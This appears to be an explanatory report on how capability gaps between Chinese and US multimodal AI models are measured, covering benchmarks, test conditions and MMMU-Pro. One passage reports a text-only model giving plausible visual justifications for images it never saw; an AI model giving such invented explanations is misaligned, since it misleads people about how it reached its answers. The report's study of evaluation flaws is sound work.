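# Measuring Capability Gaps Between Chinese and US Multimodal AI Models

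## Chinese and US multimodal models and what a gap between them means

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces images, video or audio as well as text. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading ones, and there are many published estimates of the gap between the two countries. Two estimates from spring 2026 seem to conflict, but they use different units and different models, and both rest mostly on text tasks. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), put the top US model 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one in March. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put a leading Chinese model about eight months behind the US frontier.

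### Three kinds of multimodal work

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, or word fragments. For it to handle pictures too, developers have to convert them into a form that fits the same sequence. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes one such design, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. A vision encoder cuts a picture into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A small network converts those lists into the form that the language model uses for words, and the model then processes picture and text together. For video, the encoder handles up to four consecutive frames as one block and averages them, so a clip can be four times as long before it fills the available space.

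Developers often describe such models as "natively multimodal", meaning that they were trained on pictures from early on. With the total amount of training data fixed, the Kimi Team got a visual reasoning score of 43.8 by mixing in 10% picture data from the start, compared with 39.0 when pictures were added only in the last fifth of training, where they made up half the data. Text reasoning hardly changed (58.5 with early pictures, 57.8 with late ones).

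Understanding images and video is the most familiar kind of multimodal work. The model receives a photograph, chart, scanned contract or video clip and answers in text. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, for example, takes in text, images and video but produces only text, according to Exame's *Alibaba lança Qwen4-Max, nova IA que interpreta imagens e vídeos* (2026). Many of these tasks have one right answer, so an evaluator can score them against an answer key.

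Operating a computer requires a model to act on what it sees as well as understand it. The model gets a screenshot, chooses where to click or what to type, and repeats this with a new screenshot until it finishes the task or stops. Small differences in accuracy compound over many steps. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 82% of its tasks, and a model at 98% will finish about 67%. Real models can often recover from a mistake, which reduces this effect. The ability is new to some Chinese model lines. Tencent's Hy4, announced on 4 November 2026, is the first in its series to understand images and operate a computer, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?*. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, lists computer use among the strengths of its M4 model.

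Multimodal models can also generate images or video from a description or a picture. ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 can edit one picture through as many as 100 rounds, according to IT之家's *一张图能改 100 遍、直出透明背景，字节跳动发布新一代图像创作模型 Seedream 5.5*. Liu (2026) reported in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* that MiniMax's H3 makes clips of up to 15 seconds with sound. Evaluators rely heavily on human preference because a request for a picture of a harbour at dusk, for example, has no single right answer. ByteDance had expert judges compare Seedream's output with that of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 and Google's Nano Banana 2.1.

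Companies tend to build separate models for generation. Alibaba, for example, has Qwen models for language, Qwen-Image for pictures and Wan for video (IT168, *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中*, 2026). A gap in image understanding and a gap in video generation can therefore involve different models, and often different companies.

### Who makes the models

Arena is a website where people compare the outputs of two models and vote for the better one. It has separate leaderboards for text, image understanding, documents and various kinds of generation. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists the date each model joined each leaderboard. The table below combines its entries up to 26 October 2026 with later announcements from Chinese developers.

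| Developer | Model that takes in images | Image and video generators | Weights of the model in the second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT Image 2.5 | closed |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.1 | none listed | closed |
| Google (US) | Gemini 4 Argon | Nano Banana 2.1, Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | closed |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen4-Max | Qwen-Image-3.1, Wan3.0 | closed |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | none listed | open |
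| MiniMax (China) | M4 | H3 | promised |
| ByteDance (China) | Dola-Seed-2.0 | Seedream 5.5, Seedance 2.5 | closed |
| Tencent (China) | Hy4 | Hunyuan Image 3.0, Hunyuan Video 1.5 | promised |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4.1 Flash | none listed | open |
| Zhipu (China) | GLM-5.3-Flash | GLM-Image | open |

Any such list goes out of date within weeks. By early December, OpenAI was already selling GPT-6.2 Sol, which appears in a price comparison in Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026), and Anthropic and Google had also released newer models. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026), ByteDance plans to release Seedance 3.0 late that month. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and xAI's Grok 4.7 are also US competitors in image understanding.

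Arena also doesn't add models to all its leaderboards at the same time. It added DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model behind the eight-month estimate, to its text and code leaderboards in April, but the V4 family had no entry on the image understanding leaderboard until V4.1 Flash on 9 October. Gemini 4 Argon was on the text and code leaderboards by the end of September but still not on the image understanding leaderboard four weeks later.

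The last column of the table concerns a model's weights, the parameters set during training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) notes that "open source" in AI mostly means only this. The training data and methods usually stay private. Some open-weight models are also too large to run on a laptop. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and CafeF reports that the files take up 1.56 terabytes and that running the model requires a server with about eight specialised Nvidia processors.

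In July 2026, the top Chinese models could fairly be described as open and the top US models as closed. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) contrasted the open Kimi K3 with closed rivals from Anthropic and OpenAI. That description has since become less accurate. Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) noted that Alibaba broke with its earlier flagships by withholding the model's weights. The open model in the new family, Qwen4-35B-A3B, is far smaller and takes text, images and video. Its licence allows commercial use, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). MiniMax hopes to publish M4's weights within weeks, after safety reviews, and Tencent has given no date for Hy4. In the US, Google's Gemma 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron models are open-weight and include versions that take images.

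An evaluator can test an open-weight model on hardware it controls, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but has to rely on the company's own service to test a closed one. The best Chinese model and the best open-weight Chinese model may also be different models, with different gaps to the US.

### Three ways to state a gap

Comparisons between countries usually start from the national frontier, the best score that any released model from a country has reached by a given date. Models kept in-house do not count. Different companies can set the frontier at different times, and it never goes down, because a weaker new release does not change the best score so far.

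On a hypothetical test of questions about charts, a US model scores 75% in February, and another US model scores 80% in June. The best Chinese model in February scores 60%, and a new Chinese model scores 75% in October.

The point gap is the difference between two models' percentages of correct answers on the same test. In October it is 80 minus 75, or 5 points.

The lag is the time between one country's models reaching a level and the other country's models reaching it. US models reached 75% in February and Chinese models reached it in October, so the lag is eight months.

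The rating gap is the difference between two models' ratings, which are computed from human votes. On the rating scale, which is borrowed from chess, a gap of 400 points means that the stronger side wins ten times for each loss. If 1,000 people compared answers from October's leading US and Chinese models without knowing which was which, and 550 preferred the US model's answer, the gap would be about 35 points.

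The US lead can be correctly reported as 5 points, 35 points or eight months, so a headline writer could use accurate figures to say either that China has nearly caught up or that the US is comfortably ahead.

The measures can also change independently. If the June model had never come out, the point gap in October would be zero, and if it had scored 95%, the gap would be 20 points. In both cases, the lag at the 75% level would still be eight months. The lag measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, not how far the leader has advanced since. In October, the lag at the 80% level is still unknown, except that it is more than four months.

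### Accuracy, odds and log-odds

Point gaps also have a weakness, because the same gap means a different change in errors at different places on the scale. A 5-point gain from 50% to 55% correct cuts a model's errors by a tenth, while a 5-point gain from 90% to 95% cuts them in half.

One common remedy is to use odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, or p / (1 − p). A model that answers 80% of questions correctly has odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, meaning it gets four right for each one it gets wrong. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds (here the natural logarithm).

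| Accuracy | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.10 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 |

Going from 50% to 55% correct raises the log-odds by 0.20, from 75% to 80% by 0.29, and from 90% to 95% by 0.75. The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical around 50%, so 20% correct is −1.39 and 80% is +1.39. It also turns ratios into distances, so doubling the odds always adds 0.69 to the log-odds.

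Chess-style ratings are log-odds on a different scale. The vote of 550 to 450 has odds of 1.22 and log-odds of 0.20. Multiplying the log-odds by about 174 gives the 35 rating points. However, the 0.20 describes the chance of winning a vote, while the log-odds in the table describe the chance of getting a question right, and no general rule converts one into the other.

Log-odds are very sensitive to single questions near the top of the scale. On a 100-question test, a model with 98 correct answers has log-odds of 3.89, and a model with 99 has 4.60. That one question, which may have a faulty answer key, makes about as much difference as going from 90% to 95%.

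### Who uses these figures

Governments often find the gap most useful when it is expressed as a time lag. The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and officials can watch whether the lag grows to help judge whether the restrictions slow Chinese developers. The lag also gives them a rough idea of how soon an ability that first appears in a closed US model will appear in a Chinese one, perhaps with weights that anyone can download. Because the lag is an average over past models, it is an unreliable forecast for any particular ability.

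Buyers weigh the capability gap against price. Xinhua reported that in July 2026 Kimi K3 ranked third on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at a third of Fable 5's price. A company with thousands of invoices to process may well choose the cheaper model. But list prices are a poor guide to the cost of a finished task, which is the cost that matters. On tasks that both models solved, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark. Stanford HAI expects cost, speed and reliability to matter more to buyers as the leading models' scores converge.

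Researchers use capability gaps to study how fast methods spread between countries and whether a test can still distinguish between strong models. Some developers now need such comparisons to decide how to handle their own releases. Under a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, the closer a model's abilities come to those of the most advanced systems available, the stricter the safety checks it faces before the company puts its weights online. DeepSeek compares abilities area by area, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), because a model can trail in general rankings and still be worryingly good at one task.

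## Choosing the models and fixing the test conditions

The model an evaluator picks for each country and the test conditions can both change which country is ahead. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions about pictures, the Chinese model Kimi K3 leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 0.4 points when neither model can run code, but trails it by 3.1 points when both can.

### Which model stands for a country

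Comparisons usually use the best released model from each country to measure the gap between the national frontiers. A comparison of models that anyone can download would use the best open-weight model from each country, and a buyer might compare the best models at a given price.

In July 2026, the leading country depended on which models were compared. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index behind two closed US models, so the US led among all released models and China led among open-weight ones.

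Whether a Chinese or US model is ahead at a given price depends on whether the price is per token or per finished task. The Chinese model K3 had the same token prices as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ($3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens) and was the stronger model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. Per finished task, the US model closest to K3 in cost was GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an average cost of $0.94 for K3 and $1.04 for Sol.

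Those rankings are based mainly on text and code, and the models to compare can be different for images. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model behind CAISI's eight-month estimate, is ranked on Arena's text and code leaderboards, while DeepSeek's entry for image understanding is V4.1 Flash. Arena added an updated V4 Pro in August, but only for text, code and agent tasks. The eight-month estimate is therefore a poor guide to how far China trails on images.

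Other Chinese developers have split their models in a similar way. In April, Arena added Zhipu's GLM-5.1 to its text and code leaderboards, but added GLM-5V-Turbo for image understanding. Moonshot AI faced the same problem when it chose rivals for its own model in *Kimi K2.5*, and used DeepSeek-V3.2 for the text tests and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL for the visual ones. A reader who looks only at the column headings could easily miss that the rival Chinese model changes halfway down the table.

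The two models should also come from the same period. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, at 89%, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* gives K3 81%. Moonshot has since replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro, so the eight-point difference isn't the current gap between the countries.

### Assigning models to countries

Google DeepMind's models are harder to assign to a country than most, because the company is based in London but belongs to Google. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, but treats them as American when comparing the US with China. Epoch found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the US, and that Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14.

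At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on Epoch's index, 154.0. The best model from any other company was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with 152.0, and the best Chinese model was Qwen3-Max, with 145.3. Leaving Google out would have cut the US lead from 8.7 points to 6.8. This change is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, since Epoch's interval for Gemini 3 Pro alone runs from 151.5 to 159.4.

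Including Google changes the gap much more on some visual tests. On BabyVision, a test of visual reasoning that needs little language, *Kimi K2.5* lists 49.7 for Gemini 3 Pro, 36.5 for Kimi K2.5 and 34.4 for GPT-5.2. The US leads by 13.2 points on these scores, but leaving out Google would put China ahead by 2.1.

A comparison with US models can leave out Google's without readers noticing. Moonshot's main table for Kimi K3 has two models from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and none from Google, so K3 may look stronger there than it would against the full US frontier.

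### Models that companies hold back

The national frontier leaves out the stronger models that companies keep in-house. The blogger scaling01 (2026) argued in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this makes the US lead look smaller than it is. According to the post, OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models in July 2026 because of legal uncertainty about models that could help with cyberattacks or weapons. The blogger presumed that the companies' next models, GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, had finished training, and argued that nobody would have talked about China catching up if they had released them.

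Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra appeared on Arena in the first week of September, less than two months after the argument about K3.

However, a stronger hidden model doesn't necessarily lengthen the lag, which depends only on when US models first reached China's current level. On Epoch's scale, scaling01 put K3 at about 155.5 and Mythos Preview at about 161. K3 scores between two earlier US models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months with or without Mythos Preview. A hidden model would change that figure only if it had passed 155.5 before any released US model did.

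Counting the lag between US and Chinese models from first internal use, rather than from release, would change it by the difference between the two countries' release delays. If US companies typically use a model for six weeks before releasing it, the lag would be six weeks longer only if Chinese companies released theirs immediately. Chinese companies also use models before release. Moonshot used an early version of K3 for most of its own work on optimising code for AI chips while it was still developing the model. Outsiders don't know either country's delay well, though scaling01 suggested that more thorough safety testing in the US could add about a month.

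It seems best to report the gap between released models as the main figure, because outsiders can test those models, and to give any allowance for unreleased models separately.

### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Kimi K3 has low, high and max settings. On its general index, Artificial Analysis gives K3 a score of 44 at max effort (*Kimi K3 (Max)*) and 17 at low effort. K3 produced about 160 million tokens at max effort and 32 million at low. It took 74 seconds to begin its answer at max effort and 6 seconds at low.

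The comparison is rough, because the two scores probably come from different versions of the index (the median for similar models is 18 in one and 23 in the other). The index is also mostly text and agent tasks, so the effect on a picture test could be much smaller. Still, a 27-point difference is far larger than most reported gaps between the two countries' best models.

Running the US model below its highest effort setting will usually narrow the gap, and running the Chinese model below its highest will usually widen it. Many leaderboards mix effort settings. On 9 October, Arena added DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to its image understanding leaderboard at max effort and Claude Opus 5.5 at high, although Opus 5.5 also has a max setting. On its MMMU-Pro leaderboard, Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Astra at max effort and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium, both with 89%.

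Epoch ran GPT-5.2 at four effort settings but gives the model a single index score. This is sensible for tracking the frontier, but a reader can't tell from the index how much of a lag comes from effort settings.

### Tools

Some visual tests let the model write and run code. With Python, it can crop or enlarge a picture, count pixels or measure an object instead of answering directly from the original image. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports scores with and without Python on four tests, including MathVision (mathematics problems with diagrams), CharXiv (questions about charts in scientific papers) and ZeroBench (very hard visual puzzles).

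| Test | Fable 5's lead over K3 without Python | Fable 5's lead over K3 with Python |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | −0.4 | 3.1 |
| CharXiv | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| MathVision | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| ZeroBench | 0 | 5.0 |

Access to Python raised both models' scores on all four tests. It helped Fable 5 more on three of them and K3 more on CharXiv, so tools don't consistently favour one country's models.

Comparing a model that has tools with one that doesn't would be a serious mistake. On the picture questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, Kimi K2.5's score rose from 21.3% to 39.8% when it could use tools such as web search and code.

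Computer use and coding tests also need a harness, the software that passes the model's instructions to the computer and returns the results. The choice of harness sometimes makes little difference to the score. K3 scored 67.5 on the coding test DeepSWE with Moonshot's own harness and 67.3 with a simpler public one.

An unsuitable set-up can also ruin a score. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer, *Kimi K2.5* reports 63.3% for Moonshot's model, 20.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. Taken at face value, these scores put China more than 40 points ahead of both US models. Moonshot ran the US models itself, using one prompt and one answer format for every model. An older OpenAI agent, Operator, had reached 42.9% on the same test. It is much more likely that GPT-5.2 failed to work with Moonshot's set-up than that OpenAI's newer model was so much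 worse at using a computer.

### Image resolution, video frames and language

A model may not receive a picture or video in its original form. For short videos, Moonshot gave the models in its K2.5 comparison 128 evenly spaced frames, each at most 896 pixels across. For long videos, it used 2,048 frames at 448 pixels. In a ten-minute clip, 128 frames are 4.7 seconds apart, so the model may never receive the one with the answer. In an hour-long video, 2,048 frames are 1.8 seconds apart, but small text may be unreadable at the lower resolution.

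Limits on image detail can move the gap in either direction. A low limit hurts the model that would have made better use of the missing detail. If a company's service shrinks images before its model receives them, the limit hurts only that company's model. Moonshot stated its settings but did not measure how much they change the gap.

One score in Moonshot's table suggests that input handling could have a large effect. In Moonshot's run of InfoVQA, which asks questions about infographics, Gemini 3 Pro scored 57.2 and Kimi K2.5 scored 92.6. Yet Gemini scored 90.3 on OCRBench, which also requires reading text in images. Moonshot doesn't explain the low score. It could come from how the images were given to the model or from the format of the model's answers, so I would not count the gap as a 35-point Chinese lead without a second run.

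Prompt language can also move the gap, probably towards the country whose models had more training data in that language.

### Refusals and missing answers

Evaluators usually count a missing answer as wrong. In the visual tests for *Kimi K2.5*, GPT-5.2 produced no output on about 10% of questions, even after three retries. Moonshot scored these as errors but acknowledged that GPT-5.2's true ability might be higher than its score.

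On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.2 scored 79.5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 78.5. If the failures affected a random tenth of the questions, GPT-5.2 got about 88% of the rest right, and scoring it only on those would widen its lead from 1 point to about 10. The failures were probably more common on hard questions, which would make the correction smaller, but it could still be several times the reported gap.

When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this fallback happened on 9% of tasks in Humanity's Last Exam. Moonshot AI's later model card, *Kimi K3*, reports fallbacks on 35% of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, and on 13 of 80 tasks in Moonshot's own coding test. Fable 5 scored 35 on SWE-Marathon, below both K3 (42) and Opus 4.8 (40), but Moonshot notes that the fallbacks may have lowered Fable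 5's score.

Moonshot doesn't report fallback rates for the visual tests. They may well be low, since questions about charts and geometry rarely look dangerous.

How to treat refusals depends on the purpose of the comparison. A refusal is a failure for a customer, but it hides what a model can do from someone measuring its capability. When CAISI tested Kimi K3's ability to develop cyberattacks, it switched off the safeguards on closed US models to measure their maximum capability. This widens the measured gap compared with a test of the publicly available versions.

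### Hosting and repeated runs

Several companies can host the same open-weight model. For example, Artificial Analysis lists 11 providers for Kimi K3. A provider may compress the model or set it up incorrectly, which lowers its score. Moonshot warns that K3's output can become highly unstable if the software fails to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it. Such faults mainly affect open-weight models, so they tend to make Chinese models look further behind.

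Arena accounts for hosting by listing versions of ByteDance's image generator Seedream 4 separately when they run on different platforms. In August 2026, it replaced its scores for the image generator Cosmos3 with scores from the developer's own service. Arena's changelog doesn't show how much the scores changed.

Evaluators also choose a temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Moonshot tests K3 at 1.0. *Mandela-Bench* (2026), an outside test of whether models look at a picture or rely on their memory of similar ones, used 0 for K3, which it ran on local hardware, and for two closed US models, which it accessed through their companies' services. A K3 score from one of these set-ups isn't directly comparable with a US model's score from the other.

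Because a model's answers vary randomly, it can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. Moonshot averages most of its visual scores over three runs, but its K3 table counts a ZeroBench question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. K3 scored 23 by that rule, while the 9 that Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5 was an average over three runs, so part of the apparent improvement comes from the change in scoring.

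Repeating a test doesn't remove the luck in which questions it includes. With 1,000 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 80% will usually score between 77.5% and 82.5%. Two models that answer the same questions share some of that luck, so the uncertainty in their gap is smaller than that range suggests. But K3's 0.4-point lead over Fable 5 on MMMU-Pro is still too small to count as a real difference.

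### Who ran the test

Developers choose the tests, the competing models and often the settings in their own comparisons. Moonshot's launch table for Kimi K3 has 35 rows. By scaling01's count, K3 beats Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Splitting the rows by subject is more useful than these overall totals.

| Subject | Rows | K3 beats Opus 4.8 | K3 beats GPT-5.6 Sol | K3 beats Fable 5 |
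|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Agent tasks | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision | 12 | 12 | 6 | 3 |

Vision is K3's strongest area against Opus 4.8 but one of its weakest against Fable 5, which beats it on eight rows and ties it on one. Whether K3 has caught up on images therefore depends heavily on which Anthropic model represents the US. Fable 5 is the right choice for representing the US frontier because Anthropic released it about five weeks before K3.

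The 12 vision rows also contain less evidence than 12 separate tests would, because four tests appear twice, with and without Python, leaving only eight. Moonshot made two of the eight, WorldVQA and PerceptionBench. K3's three leads over Fable 5 are small: 0.4 points on MMMU-Pro, 1.3 on PerceptionBench, and 1.3 on OmniDocBench, a test of converting documents into text.

Moonshot's choice of tests also affects the overall count. scaling01 pointed out that vision and agent tasks make up 24 of the 35 rows, and that the table has no tests of long documents and no serious mathematics. When Epoch ran K3 on its FrontierMath problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. K3 wins more rows than it loses against GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol ranks higher on the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot also states in its announcement that K3 still trails both Sol and Fable 5 overall.

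Small revisions can also change the counts. In the later model card, Moonshot AI raised K3's scores on two agent tests, Toolathlon-Verified and APEX-Agents, by more than three points each, which turned two of K3's five losses to Opus 4.8 into wins. It also raised Fable 5's score on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 84.6 to 88.0, which cut K3's lead from 3.7 points to 0.3. The vision scores did not change.

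Independent reruns of the visual tests are scarce, but Artificial Analysis reran MMMU-Pro and got 81% for K3, close to the 81.6% Moonshot had reported. This is good evidence that Moonshot did not inflate K3's score on this test, but it doesn't show whether Moonshot tested the US models at their best. The K2.5 results on OSWorld suggest that the scores in a developer's table most likely to be wrong are those of rival models.

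Outside scores for K3 on text and coding tests can be lower or higher than Moonshot's own. Artificial Analysis measured 85.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Moonshot reported 88.3, and 46.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, where Moonshot reported 43.5.

An independent evaluator's scores can also change over time. In July, Moonshot's model card for K3 listed an Artificial Analysis score of 33.4 on τ³-Banking, a customer service test. Artificial Analysis updated the test in August and now gives K3 46.0. Anyone who compared K3's new score with a US model's July score would be crediting K3 with a 12.6-point gain that may have little to do with the model.

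### What a report has to state

For other people to check a gap, the report behind it should give:

- the exact version, release date and country of each model, and any leading company that it leaves out;
- whether it compares the best released models, the best open-weight models or the best at a given price, and whether that price is per token or per task;
- the reasoning effort, tools and harness for each model;
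- the image resolution, number of video frames and prompt language;
- how often each model refused, returned nothing or passed the question to another model, and how the evaluator scored those cases;
- who hosted each model, and at what temperature it ran;
- the number of runs, the margin of error, and whether the score is an average or counts the best of several attempts;
- who produced each score, and the version and date of the test.

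## Exam-style tests of image understanding

MMMU-Pro, on which Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 swapped places once they could run code, works much like a university exam. A model's score is the percentage of its answers that match the answer key. On this test and two similar ones covering visual mathematics and charts, the best US model leads the best Chinese model by about 1 to 4 points. Some of those leads are too small to distinguish from chance, and most of the scores are now so high that they can hide real differences.

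### From a picture to a score

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original test. About 50 university students collected 11,550 questions from textbooks and websites, in 30 subjects ranging from art to engineering. The team told them to prefer questions whose answers were printed separately, such as at the back of the book. This was meant to limit contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. The team then dropped the easiest tenth of the questions.

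One question shows a political cartoon and asks which group most strongly supported the Grange, a 19th-century American farmers' organisation. The lettered options are western farmers, urban immigrants, wealthy industrialists and middle-class managers. An evaluator sends the model the cartoon, question and options, and the model usually works through the problem in writing before it gives a letter. A program then finds that letter in the reply and compares it with the answer key.

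About 94% of MMMU's questions are multiple-choice, and the rest require a number or a short phrase. Every question counts equally, so subjects with more questions affect the score more. The main test set has almost three times as many questions in engineering as in the humanities and social sciences.

MMMU's scoring program picks an option at random when it can't find a valid answer in a model's response to a multiple-choice question. Moonshot instead counted missing answers as errors in its K2.5 comparison. A model that returns nothing on 10% of four-option questions would score about 2.5 points higher under MMMU's rule than under Moonshot's.

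Failures in running the model or reading its answers can ruin a score. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), a leaderboard from an independent testing firm, lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus at 22.8%, below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The next version, Qwen 3.6 Plus, scored 84.2%, so something almost certainly went wrong in the earlier run.

To compare the models with people, Yue and colleagues gave 90 final-year students 30 questions each in their own subjects. The students could use textbooks but not the internet, and scored between 76.2% and 88.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4V, the strongest model in the first round of tests, scored 56.8% on the same questions.

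The MMMU paper examined 150 of GPT-4V's mistakes and attributed 35% to misreading the image, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. A model can therefore lead on MMMU through broader knowledge or better reasoning, even if it is no better at reading images.

### What MMMU-Pro changed

Llama 3, a Meta language model that can't process images, answered the cartoon question from general knowledge of American history. To remove such questions, *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had four text-only models answer each MMMU question ten times. It dropped any question that at least three of the models got right more than half the time, then sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 per subject.

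Human experts, with help from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. They rejected another 70 questions, mostly because the questions were only weakly related to their images, which left 1,730.

Extra answer options help because guessing shrinks the measured gap between models. Suppose one model knows the answers to 70% of the questions, another knows 60%, and both guess at random on the rest. With four options, they score 77.5% and 70% on average, a gap of 7.5 points. With ten options, they score 73% and 64%, a gap of 9 points, which is closer to the true difference of 10.

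MMMU-Pro also includes a second version of every question, presented as a photo or screenshot with varied fonts and backgrounds. The model receives a single image containing the question, the options and the figure, and has to read the question from it. The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the scores on this version and the ordinary version with ten options.

| Test version | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
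|---|---|---|
| Original MMMU (validation questions) | 69.1% | 68.3% |
| MMMU-Pro questions, four options | 64.7% | 63.7% |
| MMMU-Pro questions, up to ten options | 54.0% | 55.0% |
| MMMU-Pro questions inside the picture | 49.7% | 48.0% |

GPT-4o and Claude both lost more points from the extra answer options than from the filter. GPT-4o trailed Claude by one point with ten options but led by 1.7 points when the question appeared inside the image, so the format alone can change the order of two models with close scores.

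### Answering without the image

The filter could only remove questions that text-only models could answer in 2024, and newer ones can answer more. On MMMU's validation questions, a text-only version of GPT-4 scored 34.9% in 2023. *How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need* (2026) reports 46.2% for a more recent text-only model on the same set.

Other text-only runs scored even higher. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the text, with eight attempts per question, scored 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a test about diagrams. GPT-4o scored 52.3% on MMMU's multiple-choice questions with the images withheld, according to *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025).

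Guessing accounts for part of these scores. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), an audit of seven visual tests, removes that part by subtracting the chance score from both results:

share of the score kept without the image = (score without image − chance) / (score with image − chance)

A model that scores 70% with images and 50% without them seems to keep 71% of its score. On four-option questions, random guessing would score 25%, and subtracting that from both scores reduces the share to 25/45, or 56%.

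A model can answer a question without its image if it knows the subject, as with the Grange, or if the wording gives the answer away. To find giveaways that a model can learn, *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* trains a model on some of a test's questions and evaluates it on the rest, both without images. This raised a small Qwen model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 points on CV-Bench, whose questions are written from templates. The method found few such giveaways in MMMU, which suggests that models that answer its questions without the images rely mostly on knowledge of the subject.

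A model's explanation of its answer doesn't show whether it used the image. The Decoder reported on a text-only model that gave correct answers and plausible visual justifications for images it had never received. Some of the justifications were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

None of these audits runs the current best Chinese and US models side by side, so nobody knows how much of the US lead comes from answering questions from the text alone. The US model could lead overall even if the Chinese model gains more from the images. For example, if the US model scored 90% with images and 60% without, and the Chinese model scored 88% and 55%, the US model would lead by 2 points, but the Chinese model would gain 33 points from the images compared with 30 for the US model.

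Filtering also doesn't fully solve the problem. The designers of MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions, had excluded questions that models could answer without the image. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) still found 303 questions in the set on which a group of models was exactly as accurate without the image as with it.

That is a fifth of the test, but it probably overstates the problem, because a question that every model fails both times also counts as a tie. The audit isolates a smaller signal of 3.2 percentage points, concentrated in two categories where general knowledge could plausibly replace the picture. The audit also includes checks for wrong answer keys and for patterns in the position of the right option, which can reward guessing.

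### The current gaps

The table gives the newest scores that cover leading models from both countries. Vals AI ran its test independently and last updated its results on 1 September 2026. The other rows come from a table Moonshot AI published in July. MathVision is the visual mathematics test, and the CharXiv rows cover only that benchmark's reasoning questions about charts.

| Test | Who ran it | Best Chinese model | Best US model | US lead in points |
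|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, four options | Vals AI | Kimi K3, 88.2% | Claude Fable 5.1, 90.6% | 2.5 |
| MMMU-Pro | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, 81.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 83.0% | 1.4 |
| MMMU-Pro with Python | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, 83.4% | Claude Fable 5, 86.5% | 3.1 |
| MathVision | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, 94.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 95.8% | 1.5 |
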